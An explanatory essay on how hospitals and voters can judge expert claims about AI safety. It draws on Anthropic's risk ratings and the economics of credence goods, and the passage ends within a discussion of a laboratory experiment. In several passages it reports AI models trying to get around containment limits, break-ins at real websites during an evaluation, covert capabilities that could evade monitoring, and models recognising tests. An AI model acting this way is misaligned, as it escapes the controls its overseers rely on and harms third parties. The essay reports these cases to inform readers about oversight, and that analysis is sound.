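# How the public and customers rely on experts about AI safety when they cannot check the claims themselves

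## What it means to rely on experts about AI safety

Most people who use, buy or vote on advanced artificial intelligence cannot test whether it is safe. They depend on those who can do some of the testing: the company that built the system, outside evaluators, government institutes and academics. Patients, airline passengers and investors also act every day on assurances they cannot check. However, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that third parties scrutinize AI systems less rigorously than they do consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains.

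A safety claim states that an AI system, or the company developing it, keeps a named risk below a stated level. On 22 September 2026 the developer Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, a general-purpose model that writes software, analyses documents and can work unattended for hours. The model came with a system card, the document in which a developer reports how it tested a model. The *System Card* (2026) states that "the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is low". Misalignment means, roughly, that something in the model's workings pushes it towards conduct that a reasonable and fully informed person would find unethical, illegal or clearly objectionable.

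Suppose two people read that sentence. One is on a hospital committee deciding whether to buy the model to draft letters and summarise patient records. The other is a voter deciding whether to support a law that would require outside audits of AI developers. These readers are invented, but the claim and the documents behind it are real.

### What the hospital and the voter could check

The hospital can test whether the product does routine work by having the model summarise a few hundred old records and comparing the results with the summaries its own doctors wrote. Businesses already run tests of this kind. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) quotes an executive at Deloitte Consulting, who reported that Opus 5.5 at its lowest effort setting caught 72% of the known bugs in the firm's code reviews, against 56% for the older Opus 5 at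 high effort. Deloitte could score the model's work because it already knew what the bugs were.

Nobody has a set of known correct answers for checking whether a model is catastrophically misaligned. A model could summarise ten thousand records perfectly and still be misaligned by Anthropic's definition, which includes the sentence "Misaligned computation need not be observable."

The voter can try a chatbot too, though that would settle nothing about the law. Reading the published documents is more useful, but even there a single word can mislead. The "low" risk rating of late September sounds reassuring, although the rating had risen over the summer. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 rated the alignment risk of another of the company's models, Claude Fable 5, as very low. By 1 September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1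 rated the risk "low rather than very low", a change the company attributed to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had already made a mistake with this wording itself. In a changelog entry of 25 June, Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary of an earlier card from "low" to "very low" to match the body of the document. A careful voter could discover all this by comparing the cards, but very few will, and the comparison would not show whether either rating was right.

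Judging that requires judging the tests, which neither the hospital's committee nor the voter can do. In an evaluation of attempts to cross containment boundaries, reported at the Opus 5.5 launch, the model tried to get around its assigned limits about 85% less often than Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1. Whether that is reassuring depends on which situations the testers built, what they counted as an attempt, and whether the model could tell it was being tested. A specialist would know to ask about these things. The specialist would also want to examine what the model computes internally, but could make only limited progress, since Anthropic's definition of misalignment refers to "powerful interpretability tools that may not currently exist".

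The reasoning behind the rating is partly public. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) derives the rating from eight numbered claims. The first is that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harmful things without leaving traces that monitoring would catch. Another is that undiscovered severe misalignment across a broad range of situations is very unlikely. A third is that the company's list of ways things could go wrong is sufficient. Anthropic also sets out limitations, including that its models might have stronger covert capabilities, or recognise tests more often, than it believes.

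The blogger thezvi's long commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report*, shows how much of the company's report an informed outsider can assess. He could follow the argument, and he rejected the claim that the list of threats is sufficient but agreed with raising the rating to "low". He found some of the supporting claims hard to evaluate from outside, especially two that rest on Anthropic's experience with its own training processes. His favourable view of the report also depended on the company not having silently left out the worst.

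Even most specialists cannot see some of the relevant facts, such as what is in a model's training data or what goes wrong inside an AI company. *Trust and Trustworthiness in Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Carson, Luong and Seifert, 2025) notes that OpenAI named broad categories of source for ChatGPT but withheld the composition of the dataset, and adds that disclosure could expose developers to copyright suits. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an access path that stayed open for several weeks. For about two of those weeks, it led to a powerful model running without the filters that block biological-weapons requests. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it, and no one took the model or reached customer data. Outsiders can read about the incident because Anthropic reported it.

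Sometimes the developer does not know about a safety problem either. According to thezvi, Anthropic's models had unintended open access to the internet 141,006 times during an evaluation, three of which led to break-ins at real websites, and the company noticed only when trouble at OpenAI prompted it to review its records. Anthropic has since released a transcript from one of the incidents so that others can build on its analysis. The transcript helps specialists, but the hospital's committee would need one of them to explain it.

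### The terms

Deference is accepting a claim because an expert makes it, without assessing the expert's reasons oneself. The hospital's committee defers if it writes "misalignment risk low" in its file on Anthropic's word and checks no further. A patient defers when she takes two medicines together because the pharmacist told her they do not interact. She may have excellent grounds for believing the pharmacist, such as a licence on the wall and years of good advice, but she has not looked at the pharmacology herself.

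A verifier is a person or body, other than the one making a safety claim, that checks it on behalf of people who cannot. An everyday example is the surveyor who inspects a roof for a house buyer. Anthropic cannot be the verifier of its own claim, however careful its staff are, but METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, can. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names METR and a second organisation, Frontier Design, among the outside evaluators that tested the model before release. The house buyer hires the surveyor, whereas AI developers can substantially influence the timing and scope of the checks made on them, as Brundage and colleagues point out.

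Economists call something a credence good if the buyer cannot judge its quality even after using it. Car repair is the usual example. If the car runs well after a mechanic replaces a part, the driver still cannot tell whether the old part was worn out. A hospital can judge most of what it buys from an AI company, because after a month its doctors know whether the model's draft letters are usable. But the model's safety against rare and catastrophic failure is a credence good, because a dangerous model can also run for a year without failing if the conditions that would make it fail have not yet occurred.

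Trustworthiness is being competent and honest enough to deserve trust, whether or not one is trusted. A plumber who does sound work at a fair price is trustworthy even if his derelict-looking van puts customers off. In their review of the psychology, *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) also distinguish actual from perceived trustworthiness. They report that people judge competence and morality from very slight cues, and that irrelevant features such as good looks mislead them. A verifier with a weak method could therefore gain trust by having an attractive logo.

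Calibrated trust rises and falls with how reliable the trusted party is. People calibrate their trust in weather forecasts, for example, when they plan a picnic around tomorrow's forecast but ignore the one for three weeks away. They can do this because they later see whether the forecasts were right. They get no such feedback on the parts of AI safety that are credence goods, meaning goods whose quality people cannot judge even after using them.

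Brundage and colleagues argue that transparency alone cannot solve this problem, because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. Even with more published test results to read, the voter would still need somebody to explain what they mean.

### Trust in the machine and trust in the people who vouch for it

Much research on "trust in AI" is about whether people believe what an AI system tells them. A doctor may wonder whether to accept a dose the model calculated, or a student whether the references it gave exist. Users can often check these things themselves. Carson and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which 30 to 90% of the scientific citations produced by various chatbots contained errors. Those models are now old, but anyone can still catch such errors by searching for the article.

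This section is about whether to believe a person or organisation that vouches for a system's safety, which is a separate question from whether to trust the system's output. A doctor who has checked five hundred of the model's doses and found them all correct has good reason to trust the next one, but she has learned almost nothing about whether Anthropic's "low" risk rating is sound. Likewise, an evaluator may be entirely right that a model poses little catastrophic risk even though the model keeps making up references.

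Distinguishing trust in AI from trust in experts on AI also avoids a philosophical problem. Everett and colleagues report that some philosophers think it is a conceptual mistake to speak of trusting an AI. In their view, real trust requires good will or a response to commitments, which a machine lacks, so people can only rely on it as they rely on a chair. Even if these philosophers are right, their objection doesn't apply to trusting the staff of Anthropic or METR, who have intentions, interests and reputations, and can lie.

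### Two ways to be wrong

The hospital and the voter can each err by relying on a bad verifier or by ignoring a good one.

If the hospital relies on a bad verifier, it connects a faulty product to its records, lets its old procedures lapse, and discovers the fault when the purchase is expensive to undo and some patients may already have been harmed. The voter who opposes the audit law because a bad verifier has declared everything in order helps to leave the industry unchecked until something goes wrong. Relying on bad verifiers also does slower harm, because developers have little reason to accept strict verifiers if a lenient report sells a product just as well.

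The harm from ignoring a good verifier depends on what the verifier found. If the finding was favourable, the hospital goes without a tool that would have saved its staff hours a day, or the voter backs rules that add expense and delay for little gain in safety. If the finding was a warning, the harm can be much worse. In the part of its February 2026 risk report on automated research and development, Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk in this area was very low. METR reviewed that part, with access to material the public could not see, and replied that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR's finding is limited, since a poorly supported conclusion can still be true, but a lay reader could hardly have established it alone. Someone who has decided that all evaluators are friends of the industry will dismiss this finding along with the others.

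People can avoid ignoring a good verifier by believing every verifier, or avoid being fooled by a bad one by believing none. Believing none is easier to mistake for prudence, but it leaves the hospital and the voter knowing only what they can check for themselves, which on misalignment is almost nothing.

### Customers and the public

Unlike the voter, the hospital can decline to buy. If the assurances seem weak, it can keep its present system, at some loss of convenience, and ask again next year. It can also bargain. Brundage and colleagues recommend writing audit requirements into public procurement, with especially strong ones for fields such as health, and a large buyer could set such terms without waiting for a law.

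Members of the public bear the risk whether or not they subscribe to a model. If a model helped somebody attack a power grid, the blackout would affect non-subscribers too. Unlike the hospital, a voter has no neutral option, because both regulating the industry and leaving it as it is have consequences for her. Patients are somewhere between the hospital and the public, since they live with the hospital's purchase but most will never learn about it.

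Customers' caution also protects against less of the risk than one might hope. One supporting claim in the *Risk Report* is that catastrophic harm from outside use of the models is unlikely compared with harm from use inside Anthropic. If that is right, most of this risk comes from uses that involve no customer. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company makes heavy internal use of Model 2, which it has no plans to release, so no hospital can test it or refuse to buy it. Anthropic wrote that it was less confident in one of its assessments of Model 2 than in earlier reports, because its most concrete task-based tests no longer captured gains in capability.

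A hospital therefore has good reason to pay for a check on whether the product leaks patient data, but hardly any reason to pay for a check on what Anthropic's unreleased models do inside the company. The voter cares about those unreleased models at least as much as about leaks of patient data, but she can act on that concern only together with other voters, through a government that will also have to rely on experts.

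Philosophers have argued over how a non-expert can choose between experts, and economists have run experiments on sellers and auditors whose work buyers cannot check. Records of ratings and certificates, and the histories of steam boilers, aircraft, radioactive fallout and nuclear reactors, show how relying on experts has worked out in practice. The evidence on AI itself consists of opinion surveys and the short record of the people who now check AI developers.

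## How a non-expert can judge between experts: the philosophical arguments

In 1985 the philosopher John Hardwig argued that a layperson can be entirely rational in trusting an expert blindly. He wrote that "rationality sometimes consists in refusing to think for oneself" (quoted in Lackey, *Experts and Peer Disagreement*). A patient who accepts a diagnosis has not examined the evidence for it and would not know how to interpret that evidence. If she tried to work out the answer herself, she would probably do worse than her doctor.

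Hardwig accepted that the patient can gain knowledge in this way, but he thought she lacks a good reason to trust this doctor over another. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, points out that, on this view, someone who trusts the right expert has been lucky.

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) thought this was too pessimistic. The patient may lack her doctor's reasons for the diagnosis, but she can have her own reasons to think they are good, such as the doctor's licence and years of good advice. Goldman compares her to a juror who hears two eyewitnesses contradict each other. The juror did not see the crime, but he can find out whether each witness was at the scene and how good their eyesight is.

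Goldman asks whether anything similar works for doctors, economists and engineers. His hard case is a novice who must choose between two apparent experts who disagree, and who cannot become an expert first.

### Five kinds of evidence

Goldman names five things a novice could look at when judging between two experts: their arguments, how many other experts agree with each, how others rate them (which includes their degrees and jobs), their interests or biases, and how often they have been right before.

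Experts' arguments are of limited help to a novice, because most of what an expert says in support of a conclusion is as hard to check as the conclusion. Goldman calls statements esoteric if they belong to the expert's field and the novice cannot tell whether they are true, and exoteric if the novice can check them. A novice who cannot follow the esoteric steps can still watch how the debate goes. If one expert answers every objection and her opponent answers none, she probably knows more. But Goldman warns that coached witnesses and practised debaters can look well informed, and Levy expects a well-prepared debater to outshine a genuine expert every time, unless the expert also happens to debate well. Grundmann, in a later handbook chapter, *Experts*, doubts that debating skill deserves any substantial weight.

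Degrees, posts and prizes reflect what other experts think of someone. A university awards a doctorate when its examiners judge that the candidate has mastered the methods and basic facts of the field, so a novice who relies on the doctorate has to assume that the examiners were competent. People can also keep their credentials after they stop being reliable. Grundmann's example is Peter Duesberg, a famous virologist who later disputed that a virus causes AIDS. And people can use credentials to mislead the public. According to Levy, those who worked to cast doubt on climate science created their own institutions and prizes, and found allies with real distinctions, including Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences.

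Experts' interests are easier to find out about. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Companies may choose to sponsor studies of drugs they expect to do well, so the gap could arise without anyone lying. It is still a good reason to discount a favourable study that the drug's maker paid for. Sponsors know this, and some choose what to fund accordingly. Levy notes that the tobacco industry funded research into real but very rare causes of lung cancer other than smoking, and won friendly experts by doing so. A bias that runs through a whole field is harder for a novice to detect. Goldman imagines researchers who routinely exaggerate the strength of their evidence to outsiders because they all compete for the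 same funds.

Goldman has most hope for the track record, meaning an expert's past statements compared with outcomes that outsiders could later see. He argues that a novice can check some of these statements without knowing the field, because a statement that only experts can judge at one time (an "esoteric" one) can later become one that anyone can check ("exoteric"). In 2000, ordinary people could only guess whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to check by going outside. If an astronomer keeps getting such predictions right, a novice can conclude, without learning any astronomy, that she has some special way of knowing these things. Luck is a poor explanation when there are very many possible answers, as there were when engineers first had to find a series of steps that would land a spacecraft on the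 Moon. Experts who have proved themselves this way can then train others and vouch for them.

Much expertise leaves no such record, though. Grundmann points out that predicting is not the job of historians and philosophers, and that scientists confirm many of their predictions in laboratories, where outsiders cannot interpret the results. Credence goods, such as car repairs and protection against rare AI disasters, also leave little useful record. Levy notes that brakes that work after a repair do not show that the old pads needed replacing.

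Even perfect records would not settle the matter. In *Track Records*, Huang simulated a community of scientists estimating how often a biased coin lands heads. Each scientist tosses the coin once a round and forms her opinion partly from her own tosses and partly from the opinions of the colleagues who have predicted the tosses best. Everyone's record is public and correctly scored. Yet these scientists ended up less accurate on average than scientists who ignored one another's opinions, and high standing in the community became a much weaker sign of accuracy. Some scientists do well by luck in the early rounds, and the others move towards their opinions. Soon everyone's opinions are so alike that their records no longer show who is a good judge. Accuracy improved greatly when Huang made everyone wait 50 rounds before listening to colleagues. Other modellers have got more hopeful results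 from networks whose members learn slowly whom to trust, so the danger seems to lie in judging records early. Huang modelled researchers rather than the public, but a novice who trusts whomever the researchers most admire inherits their mistakes.

### When a second opinion counts

The remaining source of evidence is the agreement of other experts, which Goldman analyses with some simple mathematics. Suppose a householder lives below a dam and has no idea whether it is sound, so she puts the odds at even. An engineer, Ruth, says it is sound, and a second engineer, Omar, agrees. How much should Omar's agreement add to the householder's confidence?

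By Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, she should multiply her odds by two ratios:

- the chance that Ruth says "sound" if the dam is sound, divided by the chance that she says so if it is not;
- the chance that Omar agrees, given what Ruth said, if the dam is sound, divided by the chance that he agrees, given what Ruth said, if it is not.

If Ruth is right 80% of the time whether or not the dam is sound, she has an 80% chance of saying "sound" when it is and a 20% chance when it is not. She is therefore four times as likely to say "sound" if the dam is sound, so if she says it, even odds become 4 to 1, a probability of 80%.

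Now suppose Omar is also right 80% of the time and is conditionally independent of Ruth. This means that once you know the true state of the dam, knowing her opinion doesn't help you predict his. They will still often agree, because they are both looking at the same dam. His ratio is also 4, so the odds rise to 16 to 1, or 94%.

If Omar is a blind follower who repeats whatever Ruth says, he is certain to agree with her whether or not the dam is sound. His ratio is therefore 1, and the probability stays at 80%, even if a thousand more such followers agree. His ratio is also 1 if he backs Ruth only 40% of the time but does so no more often when she is right than when she is wrong, so his agreement still gives no evidence that she is right.

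Most real second opinions fall in between. Perhaps Omar has read Ruth's report and looked for errors, and agrees with her 90% of the time when the dam is sound and 60% of the time when it is not. The ratio of those rates is 1.5, which raises the odds that the dam is sound to 6 to 1, a probability of 86%. These figures are invented, but Goldman's result is general. A second expert's agreement adds evidence for a claim only if, given what the first expert said, the second is more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false.

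A minority can therefore outweigh a majority. Suppose Ruth and five engineers who merely repeat her say the dam is sound, while two others, each right 80% of the time, inspect it separately and say it is unsound. Ruth and the five who repeat her together multiply the odds that the dam is sound by 4, and each dissenter divides them by 4. If the householder started at even odds, she should now put them at 1 to 4, a 20% chance that the dam is sound, even though six of the eight engineers say it is.

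To use this result, a novice needs some idea of how the experts reached their views. Goldman says Omar's agreement with Ruth would be useful to the novice if Omar had run his own tests, or had listened to Ruth's reasons and tried hard to find fault with them. Scientists criticise one another, which gives a novice some reason to presume they are partly independent. But people in the same field also learn from the same teachers and read the same papers, and Goldman thinks this kind of dependence is widespread.

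Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, agrees with Goldman that siding with the greater number of experts is often a bad idea, but denies that a follower's agreement never adds anything. He holds that Goldman's proof rests on an illegitimate assumption and that the examples meant to support it, such as a guru with devoted followers, are unconvincing. A follower could add evidence through his choice of whom to follow. The calculation above assumes the householder knows that Ruth is right 80% of the time. Suppose instead that the householder does not know how good Ruth is, and that Omar could have followed any of a dozen engineers. If Omar is better than chance at recognising good engineers, his choice of Ruth is some evidence in her favour, even though he has never looked at the dam.

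Coady does find an important truth behind Goldman's principle. He draws it from economists' work on information cascades, in which people deciding in turn copy those before them and ignore what they know themselves. He ends with a qualified defence of siding with the view that more experts hold.

### Whether ordinary people can use the evidence

In 2011 the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argued that non-experts can judge between experts. Citizens in a democracy vote on policies that depend on science they cannot assess, which seems to conflict with the idea that they govern themselves. In Levy's account of her paper, Anderson thinks this difficulty disappears because citizens can use ordinary information to judge who is credible, even if they cannot judge what is true. They can find out with a simple web search whether someone has a degree in the subject, a doctorate, an active research career,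 or major grants and awards. The higher a person ranks by these measures, the more her word should count. Grundmann takes from Anderson several warning signs, including past fraud, misrepresenting opponents, citing only the convenient evidence and evading peer review. Anderson blames misplaced trust more on people's failure to use such tests than on the tests being too hard, so her remedies are dialogue across party lines and exposure to a wider range of information.

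Levy agrees that these are the right things to look at, but objects that judging them well takes expertise the novice lacks. Climate sceptics, for example, often admit that most climate scientists disagree with them, but blame groupthink. To answer that charge, a novice has to know how much scientists in the field should rely on one another. All scientists rely heavily on colleagues. Co-authors typically cannot repeat each other's work, and biologists accept much of evolutionary theory on trust. How much reliance is too much varies by field, and outsiders don't know where the limit is. Accusations about money raise the same problem. Someone may be paying the sceptics, but climate scientists need grants, and a novice needs some knowledge of research funding to see why the two cases differ.

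Philosophers call it epistemic trespassing when an expert judges a question outside her field, as when a virologist rules on whether a lockdown does more good than harm. Such judgements are usually unreliable. Levy argues that a layperson who tries to settle a dispute between experts is also trespassing, and with less training.

In his view, people in practice extend the trust they already have. Someone who trusts the well-known universities trusts the people who work there. A climate sceptic does the same with the sources he trusts, and he may check credentials just as carefully. He goes wrong because he started by trusting the wrong sources, and more checking will not change his mind.

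Grundmann partly agrees. He thinks agreement among experts is the best sign a layperson can have, but it doesn't help someone who cannot tell who the experts are. He argues that laypeople should start by trusting science as an institution, because at its best it selects people through training, open competition and criticism. In his view, they should withdraw that trust from any field where they learn that those standards have collapsed, as they did in Soviet biology under Lysenko.

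Levy's conclusion is strongest for the kind of dispute he discusses. He acknowledges that where a track record is easy to read, people have usually read it already and the dispute has ended. The disputes that last are therefore those where the tests have failed, so they may be a poor guide to how often the tests work.

### A dispute over diesel fumes

Grundmann describes a 2019 German dispute that lets us compare Anderson's method with Levy's doubts. European law limits nitrogen oxides in the air to 40 micrograms per cubic metre, and Germans had begun to discuss banning diesel cars from cities. At the end of 2018, the German Society for Pneumology published a position paper, drawing on 400 scientific papers, which argued that the gases harm elderly and ill people even below the limit. Dieter Köhler, a chest specialist, wrote a reply that 113 other people signed, most of them medical doctors.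 He argued that regular smokers inhale concentrations a million times higher and would die within a few months if the gases were so toxic. He accused the epidemiologists of confusing correlation with causation.

On 27 January 2019 Köhler met the epidemiologist Heinz-Erich Wichmann on a television talk show. Köhler was quick-witted and had common sense on his side, while Wichmann argued awkwardly and kept citing numbers and studies. Both held the title of professor, and the audience was baffled.

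Viewers who followed Anderson's method would have looked up the experts online. They could have learned from Wikipedia that Wichmann was researching the toxic effects of nitrogen oxides. Köhler directed a hospital and had published a textbook on lung medicine, but had never done research on these gases. The overwhelming majority of scientific experts also shared Wichmann's view. Grundmann concludes that viewers could easily have found out whom to believe.

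Levy's doubts apply at each step. A non-expert may not know whether someone who studies nitrogen oxides should outrank someone who treats diseased lungs, or whether 113 signatures represent separate opinions or repeat a single one. Köhler's main charge was that a whole field had made the same mistake. If he was right, the field's agreement was very weak evidence. Checking whether he was right requires knowledge of epidemiology.

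For a viewer with no strong feelings about epidemiologists, a few minutes on Wikipedia would still have been a better guide than the debate, which slightly favoured Köhler. The search only had to provide some evidence that Wichmann was right, not proof. A viewer who already thought environmental scientists were out to ban cars would have got nothing from the search, as Levy would expect. But either viewer might have noticed that the position paper was about elderly and ill people, and that the survival of regular smokers does not obviously answer it. Noticing that an expert has replied to a different claim takes attention more than training. However, the case cannot show that Anderson's method finds the truth, because Grundmann himself picks the better expert largely by asking whom most experts support.

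### Authority or adviser

A novice who has chosen an expert must still decide how far to let the expert's opinion override her own. Linda Zagzebski, whose 2012 account Lackey examines, thinks it should replace her own. A driver who stops at a red light because the law requires it does not weigh the law against being in a hurry. Similarly, a patient who treats her doctor as an authority keeps her own ideas about her illness but gives them no weight in deciding what to believe. She may do this if she conscientiously judges that she is more likely to reach the truth by believing the doctor than by working things out herself.

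The main argument for this view comes from the philosopher Joseph Raz. Suppose a man knows that an expert is wrong less often than he is. He gives her opinion extra weight but sometimes overrules her. He makes mistakes as rarely as she does when he follows her but as often as before when he overrules her, so he would do better never to overrule her. Zagzebski also cites experiments with coloured lights. If a green light comes on 75% of the time and a red light otherwise, rats always choose green and are right 75% of the time. People tend to choose green about 75% of the time, as if to match the pattern, and so are right only about 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25).

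Lackey objects that this reasoning supports trusting bad authorities as well as good ones. A member of a cult can conscientiously judge that she does best by believing what the group teaches, especially if the group has shaped everything else she believes. Zagzebski allows that someone can lose his authority by giving an outrageous instruction, such as a doctor who prescribes 4,000 pills an hour. But the patient can see that this is outrageous only by comparing it with what she already knows about pills, which Zagzebski has told her not to count.

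Raz's argument has a gap as well. A patient who treats the doctor's word as evidence that always outweighs her own will be right exactly as often as one who lets it replace her own evidence. If the first patient makes an exception for statements she knows to be false, she will be right more often.

Lackey thinks we should treat experts as advisers and weigh their testimony with whatever else we know, as jurors do. An adviser must also be able to explain her advice. Lackey describes an oncologist who, relying only on a competent colleague's word, tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer. The diagnosis is correct, but she hasn't seen the test results and couldn't answer the patient's questions, so Lackey thinks she should not have asserted it as an expert. Laypeople can often tell who explains well, listens and keeps an open mind, even when they can't tell who is more reliable.

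This last point does little to help the layperson find the truth, because a charlatan can also learn to explain things patiently, and Grundmann observes that people have successfully taught astrology and alchemy. Lackey's point about the layperson's own knowledge is stronger. Grundmann, who favours authority, argues that once a layperson recognises that an expert has more evidence and reasons better from it, she should stop relying on her own reasons. That advice is sensible only for evidence the expert has already taken into account. A patient rarely has evidence of her own about whether a tumour is malignant, so weighing the doctor's word and deferring to it lead her to the same conclusion. But if she remembers that a drug made her ill last time and the doctor has no record of it, she should not ignore that memory.

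When two authorities contradict each other, Zagzebski's account gives the layperson no obvious way to choose, since it doesn't allow her to weigh one against the other. Watson (2025), in *Expert Authority and Objectivity*, discusses an example from the Covid pandemic. A British expert committee advised against vaccinating children aged 12 to 15 because of uncertainty about safety, while the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommended it. Watson thinks that when specialists in the same field disagree, everyone else should suspend judgement. He also suggests that laypeople form relationships with experts in neighbouring fields, who can help them decide how far to trust a specialist. This is good advice for people who know such an expert, but suspending judgement is less help to a parent who has been offered a vaccination appointment for her child, because she still has to decide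 whether to accept it.

### How people in fact choose

Goldman and Anderson describe what a careful novice could do, and Zagzebski and Lackey describe what she ought to do. Levy claims that people already use these tests about as well as anyone can expect, but argument alone cannot establish how people behave, so this claim needs evidence from real choices.

Some of the evidence Watson cites suggests that people often choose on other grounds. In the early 1970s, Americans who called themselves conservative were more likely than moderates or liberals to report a great deal of confidence in science. By 2010 they were the least likely, and the decline was especially large among conservatives with college degrees. In Britain, shoppers who heard about a genetically modified food made more or less reasonable estimates of its safety. When they also heard that the government considered it safe, their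 confidence fell sharply.

Levy could reply that these shoppers were only extending an old distrust of the government to a new product, and that this was reasonable by their own standards. To find out whether people's trust follows reliability, researchers would have to vary the actual reliability of the person giving the assurance and see whether trust rises and falls with it.

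## Experiments on sellers and auditors whose work buyers cannot check

Economists have run similar experiments. They change the rules that sellers work under, rather than directly setting how reliable the sellers are, then record how honestly the sellers behave and how many buyers still come to them. In one large experiment, students played buyers and sellers in a laboratory. In another, auditors in India measured pollution at real factories under two different sets of rules.

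The theory predates the experiments and goes back to *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973), in which Darby and Karni coined the term "credence good". Economists already distinguished goods that buyers can judge by inspecting them, such as clothes, from those they can judge only by consuming them, such as wine. Darby and Karni added goods that buyers may be unable to judge even afterwards, and asked how market conditions and sellers' concern for their reputations affect the amount of fraud. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer (2020) list doctors, lawyers, taxi drivers, car mechanics and financial advisers among the sellers of such goods.

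Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, surveyed the theory that followed, concentrating on sellers who know better than the buyer what the buyer needs. A mechanic, for example, can cheat a car's owner in three ways. She can do too little, so that he pays for a repair that doesn't fix the car (undertreatment). She can do more work than the car needs and charge for it (overtreatment). Or she can do the right repair and bill him for a bigger one (overcharging). In AI safety the main worry is undertreatment, such as a developer running a few quick tests on a model that needs months of testing.

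Plenty of evidence shows that expert sellers respond to money. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) cites a Swiss study in which ordinary people were a third more likely than doctors and their families to undergo one of seven major operations. It also cites a survey for the US Department of Transportation, which estimated that more than half of car repairs were unnecessary. But field studies like these rarely show which rule would stop the cheating, because the researchers could not change the rules one at a time.

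### A game with two repairs

In the game that Dulleck and colleagues used, sellers offered a "high" and a "low" quality. The game is easier to follow if the sellers are car mechanics. A buyer's car has either a minor or a major fault, with equal chances, and he can't tell which. The minor repair costs the mechanic 2 and fixes only a minor fault. The major repair costs her 6 and fixes either fault. A working car is worth 10 to the buyer, and a broken one is worth nothing.

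The mechanic posts a whole-number price for each repair. The buyer sees the prices and decides whether to hand over the car. If he doesn't, they get 1.6 each. If he does, the mechanic finds out what is wrong, does one of the repairs and charges one of the posted prices.

Suppose no rules bind the mechanic, and she and the buyer both care only about money. She will always do the minor repair, because it is cheaper, and always charge the major price, because he can't tell which repair she did. The buyer can work this out. The repair will fix his car half the time, which is worth 5 to him on average, so he does better than staying away only if the price is 3 or less. At a price of 3 the mechanic earns 1, less than she gets for doing nothing. No price suits them both, so they don't trade. Together they get 3.2, when honest repairs would have given them 6 on average.

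Liability means that the seller must provide enough to solve the buyer's problem, so the mechanic has to do the major repair on a major fault. She will still charge the major price every time, but the buyer knows that his car will run, so he will pay up to 8. Her costs average 4, which leaves her with 4 and him with 2. They trade, every car gets the repair it needs, and the overcharging only moves money from him to her.

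Verifiability means that the buyer can see what the seller provided, so she can charge only for that. He still doesn't know whether he needed it. Whether this rule keeps the mechanic honest depends on her prices, as three examples show:

| Price of minor / major repair | Her profit on minor / major | What she does | Buyer's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 / 10 | 4 / 4 | The repair the car needs | 2 |
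| 6 / 8 | 4 / 2 | Always the minor repair | −1 |
| 4 / 10 | 2 / 4 | Always the major repair | 0 |

The buyer will accept only the prices in the top row, because the others leave him with less than 1.6. No other prices he would accept earn the mechanic more, so she posts 6 and 10. She then makes the same profit whichever repair she does, so she has no reason to do the wrong one.

In theory, then, either rule is enough by itself. In their survey, Dulleck and Kerschbamer had suggested that car owners could easily get verifiability by asking the mechanic to put the replaced parts in the boot.

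### What the students did

Dulleck and colleagues tested this on 936 undergraduates, who played for real money and earned about 14 euros on average. Groups of four sellers and four buyers played 16 rounds. The experimenters imposed the two rules by removing some of the sellers' options. Under liability, for instance, a seller could not choose the minor repair for a major fault.

They combined these rules with two market conditions, reputation and competition. With reputation, buyers could recognise sellers they had dealt with before and remember how those dealings had gone. With competition, buyers could compare all four sellers' prices and choose among them. Each of the four features could be present or absent, which made 16 versions of the game. In every version, buyers learned their earnings after each round, so they knew whether the repair had worked.

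The results below are from experiments without reputation or competition. "Undertreatment" is the share of buyers with a major fault who got the minor repair, and "gains realised" is the share of possible gains from trade that buyers and sellers achieved.

| Rule | Buyers who traded | Undertreatment | Gains realised | Buyer's average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 45% | 53% | 18% | 1.00 |
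| Liability | 82% | Impossible | 84% | 2.12 |
| Verifiability | 50% | 60% | 16% | 1.06 |
| Both | 82% | Impossible | 81% | 2.37 |

Liability worked almost as well as it should in theory, but verifiability had almost no effect. In both versions of the experiment without liability, the average buyer would have earned more by staying out of the market. However, sellers who were liable charged more.

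With neither rule, sellers behaved better than the theory predicts. About a quarter of them gave every buyer the right repair in all 16 rounds. About as many always gave the minor repair and charged for the major one.

Buyers responded to how sellers treated them. Without liability, they traded 57% of the time in the round after a successful repair, but only 32% of the time after undertreatment. Trade also declined over the 16 rounds. Buyers learned slowly, partly because a buyer with a minor fault could not be undertreated and so found out nothing about the seller.

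In theory, reputation should have no effect in this game unless buyers can also choose their seller. Everyone knew which round was the last, and a purely selfish seller would cheat in that round whatever her reputation. Buyers would therefore stay away in the last round, which removes her reason to behave well in the round before, and so on back to the start. In the experiment, when neither rule applied, letting buyers recognise sellers raised trade from 45% to 63%, but undertreatment stayed about the same (56% against 53%). Sellers overcharged less often, but buyers' earnings did not improve. Dulleck and colleagues suggest that reputation may have made buyers too credulous. Buyers with well-calibrated trust would have trusted sellers more only if sellers had become more reliable.

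Competition cut prices by about two units and brought in many more buyers. But where neither rule applied, 73% of buyers with a major fault still got the minor repair, and the gains realised were no higher than without competition. Buyers could compare prices, so sellers competed on price. Where liability applied, they competed so hard that they would have earned more on average by leaving the market.

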